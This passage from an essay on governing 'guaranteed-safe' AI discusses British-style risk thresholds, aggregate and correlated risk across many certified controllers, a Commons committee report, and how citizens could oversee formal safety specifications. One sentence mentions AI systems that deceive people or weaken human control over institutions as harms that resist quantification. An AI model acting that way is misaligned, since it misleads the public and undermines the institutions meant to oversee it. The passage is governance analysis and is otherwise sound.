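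The British system divides the work among several of the candidate authors. Parliament passed a law in 1974 requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Specialists proposed the methods, the regulator chose the numerical risk limits after an inquiry and public comment, companies have to show that they comply, and courts settle disputes. Guaranteed-safe AI could copy this arrangement, and companies would include the proof in what they submit. The arrangement would be harder to apply to AI systems that deceive people or weaken people's control over institutions, because there is no agreed way to count those harms as the regulator counts deaths.

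### Many small risks

A limit for each system doesn't limit the risk to society as a whole. When failures are independent, the risks build up across systems as they did across the 1,000 medicines in a warehouse:

| Systems, each with a risk of $10^{-4}$ | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

All 10,000 systems could have valid certificates. To keep their combined risk at one in 10,000, each would need a limit of about one in 100 million.

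The same is true of industrial sites. If 1,000 sites were each exactly at the HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people, the chance of at least one such accident in a year would be about 18%. This is less of a problem for industrial sites than for AI controllers, because the number of dangerous sites grows slowly and each needs land and permits, while anyone who has a certified controller can copy it in minutes.

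Copies also tend to fail together. Suppose all 10,000 systems run the same controller, and an unusual event with a probability of $10^{-4}$ would make them all fail. The chance of any failure is $10^{-4}$, but the country could lose power everywhere at once. The average number of failures is one, the same as if each system failed independently with a probability of $10^{-4}$. Most people would probably consider the simultaneous failure much worse, which is a good reason to use a risk curve instead of a single probability.

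Certified systems can also interfere with each other. The controllers for a northern and a southern power grid might each rely on importing power from the other region in an emergency. Both proofs could be valid if each world model treats the other region's spare capacity as available. But in a nationwide cold spell, neither region would have power to spare, so neither controller could import the power it needs.

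Somebody therefore has to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the systems. If Parliament limited the yearly risk from all AI grid controllers to one in 1,000, and 200 were in use, each could have a limit of one in 200,000. The next company to apply would need a share of the existing operators' allowance. The regulator would also need a rule about what counts as one system, or a company could split its controller into ten parts and claim ten allowances. No individual developer or operator can make these decisions, since each sees only its own system.

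### What Parliament has asked for

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable.

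That would give ministers the final word over companies, experts and assemblies. This is reasonable because ministers can consult all the others and voters can remove them. But ministers also want investment and economic growth, which gives them a reason to prefer a loose limit.

Several of the other gaps determine whether a threshold would have any effect. The committee found that Britain lacks independent verification of developers' safety claims and the power to obtain access to models or halt a deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so a British limit could govern how people use those models in Britain but not how the firms build them.

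The government normally has two months to reply to such a report. Its first public reaction came on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in Parliament. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham offered four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne welcomed them as close to the committee's own. Independent verification would help to enforce a risk threshold, but the principles include neither a threshold nor a body to set one. Burnham called them the start of a conversation that Britain would continue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

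A government that accepted the committee's position would still need someone to work out the numbers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with particular harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them. A limit on the combined risk from thousands of systems would be very hard to enforce without a coordinating body.

### Can citizens oversee a formula?

A written specification gives the public something definite to debate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that requiring developers to supply quantitative safety assessments lets society mandate a clear level of safety, for instance as a risk curve. A legislature could change a limit from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, and every certified system would have to be certified again. Legislators have no such number to change for a model trained on human ratings.

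Most citizens would need others to read the specification and world model for them, because few can read temporal logic and a realistic world model would be far longer than any formula in the specification. People already rely on lawyers, journalists, inspectors and campaigners to read tax law and nuclear safety cases. Bachmann and colleagues likewise expect that civil society organisations or regulators may have to represent the public in technical decisions. This can work if some of the readers are independent of the developer and have the money and the legal right to challenge it, as the objectors at Sizewell did.

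A more serious problem is that people may debate the acceptable probability of an event when the definition of the event affects the measured risk more. Suppose an assembly debates whether the acceptable risk of a blackout should be one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, a difference of a factor of ten. An engineer then defines a blackout as a power cut of more than an hour instead of more than a minute. If only one in 50 of the power cuts longer than a minute lasts more than an hour, that definition lowers the measured risk by a factor of 50.

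People can notice this without reading logic. A panel could read descriptions of twenty evenings, including one when the power was off for 40 minutes, and say which count as failures. Auditors could then check whether the formula gives the same answers. Most people could answer yes-or-no questions like these, which are the kind Choo and colleagues use. Like any audit by example, this would miss failures that nobody thought to include.

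The public will also need a version of the specification in ordinary language, and the version citizens approve may not match the formula that the verifier checks. If a certified controller leaves a patient without power for 40 minutes and she dies, her family will reasonably feel that the operator broke its promise, even though the proof is valid. The law would have to settle in advance which version prevails. The approaches the Commons committee recommends include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could make a developer liable even when its system met the formula. Developers would then have a good reason to correct a formula that didn't match what people had agreed to.
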